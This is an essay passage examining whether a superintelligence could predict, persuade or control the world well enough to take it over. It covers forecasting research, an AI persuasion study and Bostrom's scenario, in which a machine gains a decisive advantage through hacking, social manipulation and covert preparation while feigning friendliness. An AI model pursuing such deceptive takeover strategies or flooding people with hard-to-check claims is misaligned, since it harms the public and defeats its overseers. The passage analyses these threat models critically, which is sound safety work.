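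Popper's argument also has a gap that matters for superintelligence, because his proof applies only to a predictor's own future knowledge. A predictor that already knows more than a society does can foresee some of what that society will learn. A chemistry teacher can say fairly accurately what her class will find in next week's experiment. Similarly, a superintelligence that had already worked out the next fifty years of physics could predict much of what human physicists would discover, if not when. But once it began to act on what it knew, its own later discoveries would also affect history, and it couldn't foresee those in detail.

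### MacIntyre's sources of unpredictability

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted Popper's point and illustrated it with the invention of the wheel. Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel would have had to explain what it was, and would have invented it by doing so. MacIntyre also gave three other reasons why social life is hard to predict.

One limit on prediction is that people can't predict decisions they haven't made yet. If Anna is still choosing between two jobs, she can't predict which she will take. A friend who knows her well might, but the friend can't fully predict Anna either if the friend still has to make choices that will affect her. A superintelligence would be in the friend's position while it was deciding what to do about people. This would limit its planning less than it might seem, because a planner mainly needs to know how people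 would respond to each option, and it can try to work that out before choosing.

MacIntyre also compared social life to a game whose players try to outguess and mislead one another. In some games intelligence doesn't help. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will win, lose and draw equally often in the long run, however clever the opponent. But people rarely decide by rolling dice, and when they try to be random in their heads, they tend to fall into patterns that a computer can exploit. In most real conflicts, some moves are also much better than others, so choosing at random would work badly.

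His last source of unpredictability is accident. According to one story, Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and left too much of the battle to Marshal Ney. Small accidents can change large events, much as small changes in the atmosphere can make weather hard to forecast.

MacIntyre accepted that people are predictable in some ways. He noted that they keep to timetables so that others can rely on them, and that large groups show steady statistical patterns. Smartphone records support his point about timetables. *Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life* used them to predict where people would be during the day, and the best of four methods scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

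### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People who hear a forecast can make it true or false by acting on it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it will fail and all withdraw their money. A warning about a traffic jam can turn out to be wrong if enough drivers respond by taking another road.

This might seem to make accurate public forecasts impossible, but the economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that it often doesn't. Suppose that a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that some of her supporters stay at home if they hear she is ahead. If *p* is the published forecast of her share, her actual share might be

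*R*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5(*p* − 0.5).

If a pollster announces that a candidate will get 60 per cent of the vote, she gets only 55 per cent. If the pollster announces 56.7 per cent instead, she gets exactly that, and the forecast is right. Simon proved that at least one correct forecast exists whenever the result changes smoothly with the announcement. There is no correct forecast for the lamp that does the opposite of what is predicted, because it can only be on or off.

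To find the right number, the pollster has to know how voters react to polls, which is often harder to learn than how they intend to vote. Sometimes more than one forecast can be right. Merton's bank will fail if customers expect it to fail and survive if they expect it to survive, so a forecaster whom everyone trusted could publish either forecast and be correct. A superintelligence with aims of its own could then use its forecasts to influence people as well as to describe what they will do.

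### Possibilities that nobody can list

Forecasters usually start from a list of things that could happen and give each a probability. In *Reinventing the Sacred* (2008), the biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that nobody could ever complete such a list for living things and economies, because things keep acquiring new uses. The swim bladder, which keeps a fish at the right depth, came from the lungs of earlier fish. He also tells of engineers building a tractor whose heavy engine broke one chassis after another, until someone noticed that the engine block was stiff enough to serve as the chassis. He thinks no one could have listed all the possible uses of a lung or an engine block in advance.

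Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, similarly writes that interactions bring in new variables, and that solving a problem can change the problem. He estimates that nobody can predict a car's position much more than two minutes ahead, because the driver's route depends on other drivers, pedestrians, road works and text messages.

Kauffman is probably right that nobody can list every possibility. But a forecaster can add "something not on this list" and estimate its probability from how often surprises have happened before. An investor can reasonably expect that some of the largest companies in thirty years will sell products that don't exist today, even though she can't buy shares in those companies yet. A superintelligence would presumably think of many more possibilities than people do but still miss some.

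### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). They argue that artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible.

1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which together form a complex dynamic system.
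2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.
3. So no computer can equal human intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean roughly a system that takes in energy from its surroundings, whose parts keep changing how they affect one another, and whose behaviour depends on its history and context. A few equations describe the solar system very well because it is not complex in this sense. Minds and societies are complex systems, so records of their past behaviour are not a fair sample of what they will do next. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) reports that, when the first edition came out, Smith said getting past these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

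The second premise is plausible if it means an *exact* model. But the atmosphere is also a complex system that runs on outside energy, and meteorologists model it well enough to give useful forecasts up to ten days ahead. Whether a model is good enough depends on its purpose, so the premise needs to specify one.

Even if nobody can model a brain, the conclusion follows only if a machine must model one to match what brains do. Developers of language models didn't try to model brains, yet their systems can hold a conversation on almost any subject, write software and solve open problems in mathematics. The first edition of the book, published in 2022, the same year ChatGPT was released, had a chapter arguing that machines would not master human language. By ordinary standards of performance, that forecast now looks wrong.

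Landgrebe and Smith argue in the second edition of their book that their arguments also apply to language models. According to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, from a podcast he appeared on, Landgrebe thinks the models learn surface patterns and produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts. He may be right about what the models grasp, but a system that could out-argue and out-plan people without grasping anything could still rule the world, contrary to the book's title. To defend the title, he and Smith would have to name tasks that ruling the world requires and that such systems will always fail at.

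A weaker version of their argument does hold up. A model trained on the past can go badly wrong when a society changes. But so can human experts, and the argument doesn't establish how wrong the model will be or how soon.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict what had happened to a group of American children by the age of 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. Social scientists had followed 4,242 families since the children's births around 2000 and recorded 12,942 variables about each family by the time the child was nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had been evicted, had suffered material hardship, or had a main carer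 who had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and made predictions for the rest.

The organizers scored each set of predictions by

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

An *R*² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than guessing the average for every child. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² uses squared errors, these scores make the predictions look better than they are. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and 0.05 means it is 2 to 3 per cent smaller.

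The organizers also tried a simple statistical model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This model did only slightly worse than the winning entries and better than many of the others, so the teams gained little from the thousands of other variables or from more elaborate methods.

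Their predictions were also very similar. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. This suggests that something the teams shared, such as the data, limited their accuracy, though they might also have all missed the same thing.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, checked whether the six outcomes had been unusually hard to predict. They used data on the same families to predict 484 facts about life at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each.

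| What the models predicted at age 15 | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents were married to each other | 0.63 |
| The child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Typical fact about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Typical fact about the child only | 0.02 |
| Typical fact of all 484 | 0.03 |

The chosen model did no better than the average for 31 per cent of the outcomes. For the typical outcome, it improved on a single-variable model by only 0.01.

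The models did best at things that change slowly or along a familiar path. A model can predict these well without capturing much about why lives turn out as they do. For example, Cantrell and colleagues predicted height almost as well using only the child's sex and height at nine as with their most elaborate method. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, calls a related effect "illusory predictability". A scientist's h-index, a measure of how often others cite her papers, is easy to predict because it builds up over a career, so a good forecast of it may reveal little about her future work.

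### Which errors could a better model remove?

After the Challenge, the sociologist Sara McLanahan, who had helped organize it, gave VentureBeat two explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists are missing some important variable. A superintelligence could help find a missing variable, but it might not be able to predict luck.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the reasons by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the winning model had got badly wrong. They also split the expected error of a prediction into two parts. Let *X* be everything the survey recorded about a child, *Y* the child's actual grades, and *f*(*X*) the model's prediction. Then

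E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y*|*X*))²].

The first term on the right, which they call irreducible error, measures how much the grades of children with identical records differ. Since a model has to give such children the same prediction, no model can remove this error. The other term, learning error, measures how far the model's prediction is from the true average for children with that record. A better method or more examples can reduce it.

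The interviews show where some of the irreducible error came from. The model predicted average grades of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles, who got 1.75. He attended an online school and that term had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. The model predicted 2.71 for a girl called Hennessey, who got 1.25. At nine she had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest available answer, but the two were physically fighting. Another girl, Lola, did much better than predicted, partly because of grandparents and an elderly neighbour whose help the survey hadn't recorded.

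These cases show that the error is "irreducible" only for someone who has nothing but the survey, so the word is misleading outside this setting. Better questions at age nine could have revealed the fights in Hennessey's home and the people who looked after Lola. Charles's term in the basement hadn't happened yet, but someone who kept watching him would have known about it within weeks, long before his grades came out. Only a prediction made six years ahead would require foreseeing the move, and it is not clear that any amount of data would be enough for that.

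The Challenge data can't show how much of the total error was irreducible. Measuring it directly would require comparing children with identical records, and with 12,942 variables, almost certainly no two children have the same record. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

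More data might not settle the question either. In a 2023 version of *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues explain that adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding questions reduces irreducible error but can raise learning error, because the model has more to learn from the same number of families. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) raises the possibility that ordinary surveys are too small for machine learning.

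Some evidence suggests that better questions help. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a much larger set of official records, largely because the survey asked people whether they wanted children. To someone with only the official records, some of the difference between families would have looked like luck. But the interviewers in the Challenge study found no short list of missing questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. Cantrell and colleagues also didn't test the newest methods, such as networks already trained on many other data tables, so learning error may still fall.

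### The spread of posts

Social media posts give researchers far more cases for studying luck. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using information about the posts, the people who wrote them and those people's past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation.

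Martin and colleagues then simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network similar to Twitter. In a simulation, unlike in real data, researchers can release the same post into the same network many times. If it spreads widely in some runs and disappears in others, no forecast based on the starting conditions can be right every time. They concluded that realistic limits on accuracy were close to what they had already achieved, and were probably even lower in systems where data are harder to get.

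This is better evidence of a real limit than the Challenge provides, but it depends on how the simulation works. In the simulation, whether a user passes on a post partly depends on chance. For a real user, it might depend on mood, the time of day or what a friend has just said. A predictor with access to those facts could treat less of the process as random. The limit therefore applies to anyone who knows about as much as the researchers did, but it may not apply to a machine that reads everyone's messages.

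Forecasts also improve once a post has started to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014), a study of sharing on social networks, took posts that had already been shared a certain number of times and predicted which would reach the median final size for posts that got that far. About half do, so a guess is right half the time, but the predictions were much more accurate. A planner who can wait and watch therefore has a much easier task than one who must predict everything from the start.

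### AI forecasters in 2026

Political and economic events are harder to study in bulk, but they are closer to what a superintelligence with plans for the world would need to predict. In most tests, forecasters give a probability for each event. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

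People differ widely in how well they forecast events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study that found superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So at least some of the ordinary forecasters' errors came from poor judgement rather than from events that nobody could have foreseen.

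AI systems have been catching up quickly with the best human forecasters. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a running comparison in which AI models and people answer the same kinds of question about events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have seen the answers in their training data. Professional forecasters were still ahead then, but Metaculus projected that AI might overtake them by the middle of 2027.

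In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

The leading entrants are language models with extra software for doing research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that was asked whether colds would become half as common in America by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that such a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. It can therefore base nearly every part of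 a forecast on historical records, while a person in a hurry would have to rely on judgement.

He also warns against reading too much into these results. Parity on ForecastBench means the researchers couldn't detect a statistical difference between the AIs and the people, and a larger test might find one. He compares tournament results to exhibition matches because they don't pit the same forecasters against each other under strict conditions. Stories of profits are even weaker evidence. One developer reportedly turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months, but nobody has published a count of the developers who tried the same thing and lost.

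Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a certain step, and these contests mostly leave them out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the top superforecasters.

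In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. These results only begin to test that prediction, but they make it look much less safe than it did when they wrote it. It has not failed yet, because parity is not outperformance, the Cup covered many subjects besides geopolitics, and none of these contests matched AI directly against a team with tools.

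Scores over the next few years may also help show how much of the remaining error comes from events that nobody could foresee and how much comes from poor forecasting. If most of it is unforeseeable, AI forecasters should level off not far above the best human forecasters. If they keep pulling ahead, poor forecasting caused much of the error that had seemed unavoidable.

### Persuading people

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The closest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In most of its experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

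The AI systems changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare, and could win up to 1,000 pounds. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but it still led by 4.1 points.

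The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters did. Under that restriction, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and the volunteers could hardly tell which claims were false. This suggests that the AI did not need an unusually good model of each listener, since many factual claims in quick succession tend to sway most people.

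In a separate experiment, each volunteer could donate any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on the volunteers' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

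Hackenburg and colleagues did not test persuasion against self-interest. Donors gave up a few pence for a cause they may well have approved of, and nobody tried to talk the volunteers into handing over their savings or revealing a password. Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is therefore still open. Among the other things Hackenburg and colleagues say they did not test are speech, face-to-face meetings, high-stakes decisions such as how to vote, and repeated conversations. All the persuaders were strangers to the volunteers, who had chosen to take part in paid surveys. A friend might be more persuasive than any stranger, and so might a machine that talked to someone every day and became something like a friend.

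Average effects like these would be much more useful for some plans than for others. A shift of two points among millions of voters could decide a close election, and a machine could try to cause that shift without being able to predict how any one person would vote. A plan that needed a particular engineer to disobey an order would depend on knowing how that engineer was likely to act.

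## Does controlling the world require predicting it?

Critics who think the world is too unpredictable for a superintelligence to dominate usually rely on an argument like this:

1. To take control of the world, a machine would need a plan that reaches far into the future.
2. Such a plan works only if the machine can predict how the world will respond to each step.
3. Nobody can predict the world that far ahead, however intelligent they are.
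4. So no machine can take control of the world.

The third line is true of many systems, but the second is doubtful. A driver who can't predict where her car will be in ten minutes can still reach a city 500 kilometres away, because she watches the road and corrects her steering. Someone firing a cannon has to aim correctly beforehand. The argument therefore depends on whether taking control of the world is more like driving or firing a cannon.

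### Bostrom's route to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom argues that a system that improves fast enough could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else catches up. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to his book, lists six "superpowers" that would help. A system has one of these only if it is substantially better at the relevant task than the rest of civilization combined. It wouldn't need to start with all six, because a system that was very good at AI research could use that skill to build the others.

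| Ability | What it is for | Need for long-range prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Low: it can test each change and keep what works |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals against opposition | High, unless it can revise the plan |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping control | Low for swaying crowds, higher if one person's choice is crucial |
| Hacking | Stealing computers and money | Low: it soon learns whether an attack worked |
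| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space travel | Low: it can choose designs that behave predictably, but it needs experiments |
| Economic productivity | Paying for everything else | Low: it has to be cheaper or better than its competitors |

Only strategy clearly depends on seeing far ahead, while the others depend mostly on speed, skill or numbers. In Bostrom's scenario, strategy matters most during covert preparation, when the machine makes a robust long-term plan and pretends to be friendly. A robust plan works in many futures, so it needs less prediction than a precise one. For example, a machine that attacked ten data centres wouldn't need to know beforehand which of them had a weakness, though its chances would be worse if a failed attack on one alerted the others.

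Bostrom also thinks that a patient, careful agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence, because it would have plenty of time to correct its mistakes. If he is right, foresight matters most while others can still interfere. But Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher, complains in the review *Superintelligence* that people often discuss arguments that such disasters are possible as if they showed that the disasters were likely. The list of superpowers describes abilities a machine could use to take over, but it doesn't show that any machine will have them.

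### Control by feedback

A controller that uses feedback measures the state of a system, compares it with the target, corrects it and measures again. Someone balancing a broom on her palm does this several times a second. She can't predict where the broom will be in a minute, but she only needs to notice which way it is starting to fall.

Engineers can even hold some unstable things steady without measuring them. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over. If a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it stays upright, and it returns to upright after a gentle push. For a weight on a light rod of length *L*, the condition is

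*a*²*ω*² > 2*gL*,

where *a* is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, *ω* is 2π times the number of shakes per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20-centimetre pendulum that moves 1 centimetre each way needs about 32 shakes a second. The motor doesn't predict or correct anything. It changes the system so that the upright position becomes stable. Gwern gives an everyday version of this approach. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owners put barcodes on the floor to tell it where it is.

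In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a chaotic system with very small adjustments. A chaotic system keeps passing close to patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them, but it soon drifts away from each one. Their method is to wait until the system comes near a chosen pattern and then nudge it back each time it begins to leave.

Guinn's rule for a jumping object, in which each new position is the square of the last one minus 1.9, makes a good example. An object at about −0.966 would stay there, because squaring that number and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again. But if the object is off by a small error *e*, the error grows about 1.93-fold at each step and changes sign. Suppose that a controller can change the constant 1.9 by at most 0.02. It waits until the object happens to land within 0.01 of −0.966, which might take a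 few hundred steps. For the next step, it replaces 1.9 with

1.9 − 1.93*e*.

This cancels the growth and leaves an error of only about *e*². An error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001.

Now suppose the controller can measure the position only to within 0.001. If it only forecast the position, its error would reach a metre after about 11 steps. If it corrects the object's position at every step, the object stays within about 0.002 of the target for as long as the controller keeps working. Each correction requires a prediction only one step ahead, so the forecast horizon doesn't limit how long control lasts.

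Later in 1990, William Ditto and two colleagues used the method to steady a metal ribbon that was bending chaotically in a changing magnetic field. Chaos can even reduce the effort needed for control, because a small push now has a large effect later. In 1985 a NASA spacecraft reached a comet on very little fuel because engineers used the sensitivity of its path to the gravity of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun.

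### Why societies are harder to control

Feedback control requires frequent measurements, fast corrections and a way to act on the system. In the jumping-object example, a controller that acted only at every tenth step would let an error of 0.001 grow about 700-fold between corrections, and it would lose control of the object. Feedback control also requires rough knowledge of how the system will respond. A physicist can learn this in a laboratory by repeatedly pushing a ribbon and watching how it moves.

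Feedback is harder to use on a society. Governments usually publish figures for economic output once a quarter and revise them later, and a change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices. Central banks still keep inflation near a target in many years, so feedback can work on whole societies. But central banks have legal authority over interest rates, they use it to control only inflation, and they missed their targets badly in 2021 and 2022.

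A superintelligence might be able to measure much faster, for instance by reading messages and market prices as they appeared. It could try to get access to them by paying, persuading or hacking. But people, unlike a pendulum, can notice that someone is trying to control them and resist. To avoid being noticed, the machine might have to keep its influence too small to correct a large error.

The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke also holds a system near a pattern it already passes through. A takeover would move society into a state it has never been in, where nobody has records of how it responds to intervention. A machine could still take small steps and learn as it went, if it had time and could undo its mistakes.

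### The remark attributed to von Neumann

Defenders of powerful AI often quote John von Neumann. In Gwern's version, von Neumann said that we shall predict all stable processes, and "all processes that are unstable we shall control". Gwern traces these words to *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), in which the physicist Freeman Dyson summarizes a lecture on weather prediction that von Neumann gave in about 1950. Dyson's book appeared nearly forty years after the lecture, so von Neumann may not have used these exact words, and it is safest to treat the sentence as Dyson's account of what he thought.

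A shorter version that circulates online, "What we cannot predict, we shall control", makes a much broader claim. It includes processes that are unpredictable because nobody can measure or reach them, and nobody can control those either. In Dyson's version, people can control an unstable process because its instability lets a small push in the right place have a large effect.

Dyson told the story as a failed dream. He wrote that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. Two years later, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that this was too pessimistic for small laboratory systems, but his claim still describes the weather fairly well. Steering the atmosphere would require measuring it in great detail and pushing it in many places, and no one has come close to doing this.

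### Adapting instead of predicting

Gershenson distinguishes prediction, which lets a system act before a disturbance, from adaptation, which lets it change its behaviour in response to one. He recommends adaptation for problems that change faster than anyone can find the best solution.

Gershenson's main example is traffic lights. Engineers usually time them by predicting when an average flow of cars will arrive. In his scheme, each light gives preference to the street with more demand. Cars on quieter streets wait a little longer, so others join them and they form groups. A large enough group can turn the next light green before it arrives, and the gaps between groups let other traffic cross. The lights synchronize without communicating directly. Gershenson reports that this cuts waiting times by more than half. He also describes a similar method for public transport that did better than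 the theoretical optimum, presumably because the theory had left something out.

Gershenson still thinks prediction is useful, but he calls perfect control of open systems "utopic". An open system is one affected by its surroundings, which includes almost everything in the real world. However, a superintelligence wouldn't need perfect control to be very powerful, just as people don't need it to run cities.

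Adaptation works well at a junction because a bad decision delays traffic by a few seconds and the light can soon be adjusted. It works less well if the first mistake is fatal. The Spanish conquests in the Americas are examples of both. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another of Grace's guides, one reader offers Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Other readers object that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replies that a machine could find human allies too.

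Neither Cortés nor Pizarro could have predicted the course of his campaign, and both improvised. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men with similar weapons into Florida in 1528, improvised too, but only four of his men are known to have survived. Anyone who counts only the successful conquests will overestimate how reliably a small, well-armed group can take power by improvising.

### Being better than the competition

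The outcome of a conflict depends on how an agent compares with its rivals. Gwern points out that an athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second, and that a shipping company whose routes were 1 or 2 per cent more efficient would have a major advantage. Small advantages can also compound, as they do over a series of chess games. So a superintelligence might beat us even though it would predict the weather badly in absolute terms. Where chaos leaves little room for better forecasts, its advantage would have to come from something else, such as inventing better weapons or doing the work of millions of people.

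Bostrom's standard is also much higher than winning a race, because a machine would have to be stronger than everyone else *combined*. One estimate in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* was that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. A thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments would be more likely to seize a very productive company's assets than the company would be to steal from everyone else without serious consequences.

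Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in AI ability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. If the change came slowly, others would have time to invest in AI research too. A decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on the speed of an intelligence explosion, which forecasters can't yet estimate well.

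### Does more intelligence bring more power?

*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) is a review of Bostrom's book by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Davis accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people but doubts that they would become correspondingly powerful. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to that between a person and a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

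He also thinks Bostrom treats a superintelligence as practically omnipotent, able to outwit eight billion people who don't want to die. He argues that "all that running faster does is to save you time", because a machine running at a tenth of the speed can do everything the faster one can in ten times the time.

Rob Bensinger answered Davis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he says that Bostrom never claims a superintelligence would be omnipotent and that Bostrom's argument doesn't need it to be. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though humans can't do a great many things.

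Bensinger argues that a fast machine is dangerous because it saves time. A group of artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. A slower rival could eventually have the same ideas, but would lose long before then. This is a good reply to Davis, whose comparison leaves out competition.

However, 2,700 years' worth of thinking would not produce as much scientific progress as 2,700 years of research, because Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. A drug that needs six years of trials would still need them however fast the machine thought. Bensinger concedes in a note that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it might matter more than the machine's speed, and people could more easily monitor its progress.

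Davis's point about brains is harder to dismiss. A reader notes in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* that human intelligence can't have changed enough in the past 20,000 years to explain how much more people can do now. Most of the increase came from culture, including writing and accumulated knowledge. So intelligence alone may bring less power than Bostrom's comparison suggests. A machine trained on human writing would start with much of that culture, but it would still lack factories, laboratories and power stations unless people gave it access to them.

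### Slow experiments and physical limits

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that shares its title with Becker's chapter. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would hardly matter.

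He borrows his reasoning from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. In the same way, extra intelligence stops helping when something else is scarce. Amodei lists five things that might be:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the results of another.
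- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** He thinks that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and clinical trials slow down even inventions that work.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

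Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these obstacles over time. A machine could design a better particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. He also thinks that some delays come from a lack of ideas. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He admits that this is an educated guess, but CRISPR is a useful example of a delay that experiments didn't cause.

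Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn the example of the planes and pilots into a model of the economy. Konrad Kording studies AI and neuroscience, and Ioana Marinescu is an economist. They divide production into a physical part *P*, such as machines and manual work, and an intelligence part *I*, which covers everything that someone could do remotely. If the two parts have equal weight, a simple version of their formula for total output *Y* is

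*Y* = (½*P*^*ρ* + ½*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The number *ρ* describes how easily one part can replace the other. The parts are complements when *ρ* is below zero, meaning each is of limited use without the other, and substitutes when *ρ* is between zero and one. The table keeps *P* at 1 and increases only *I*.

| Intelligence, *I* | Output if complements (*ρ* = −1) | Output if substitutes (*ρ* = ½) |
|---|---|---|
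| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | about 250,000 |

If intelligence and physical work are complements, a million times as much intelligence only doubles output. Kording and Marinescu think this case is more realistic. As evidence, they cite that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cheaper computers have added only moderately to economic growth. But the IQ evidence covers only the narrow range of human intelligence. They take their value of *ρ* from an economic estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing, so it doesn't measure how well intelligence can replace physical work.

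The model is also less informative about power than about prosperity. The limit holds only while *P* stays fixed, and a machine that controlled robots and factories could build more of both. Even a doubling of effectiveness could decide a conflict between two armies with the same weapons, although further intelligence would add nothing.

Some of Amodei's limits would also restrain a hostile machine much less than a helpful one. A machine trying to cure cancer within the law has to wait for clinical trials, but one trying to disable a power grid doesn't need permission. Amodei says that an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, would not want to break laws or harm people, but that the same can't be assumed of an unaligned one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the dangers of AI, he says that the level of AI that makes him worry for civilization is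 the one he described in 2024, with all those limits on what it could do.

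## Can a human mind be merged with a machine or copied?

Kurzweil expects people to live on as partly or wholly artificial minds. Cheaper computing alone can't make this happen, because someone also has to understand individual brains well enough to connect them to computers or rebuild them. Connecting a brain is easier than copying it in one way, because a living brain can learn to use a new part, much as people learn to use tools, while a copy depends on what its makers managed to record.

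### The steps of the merger

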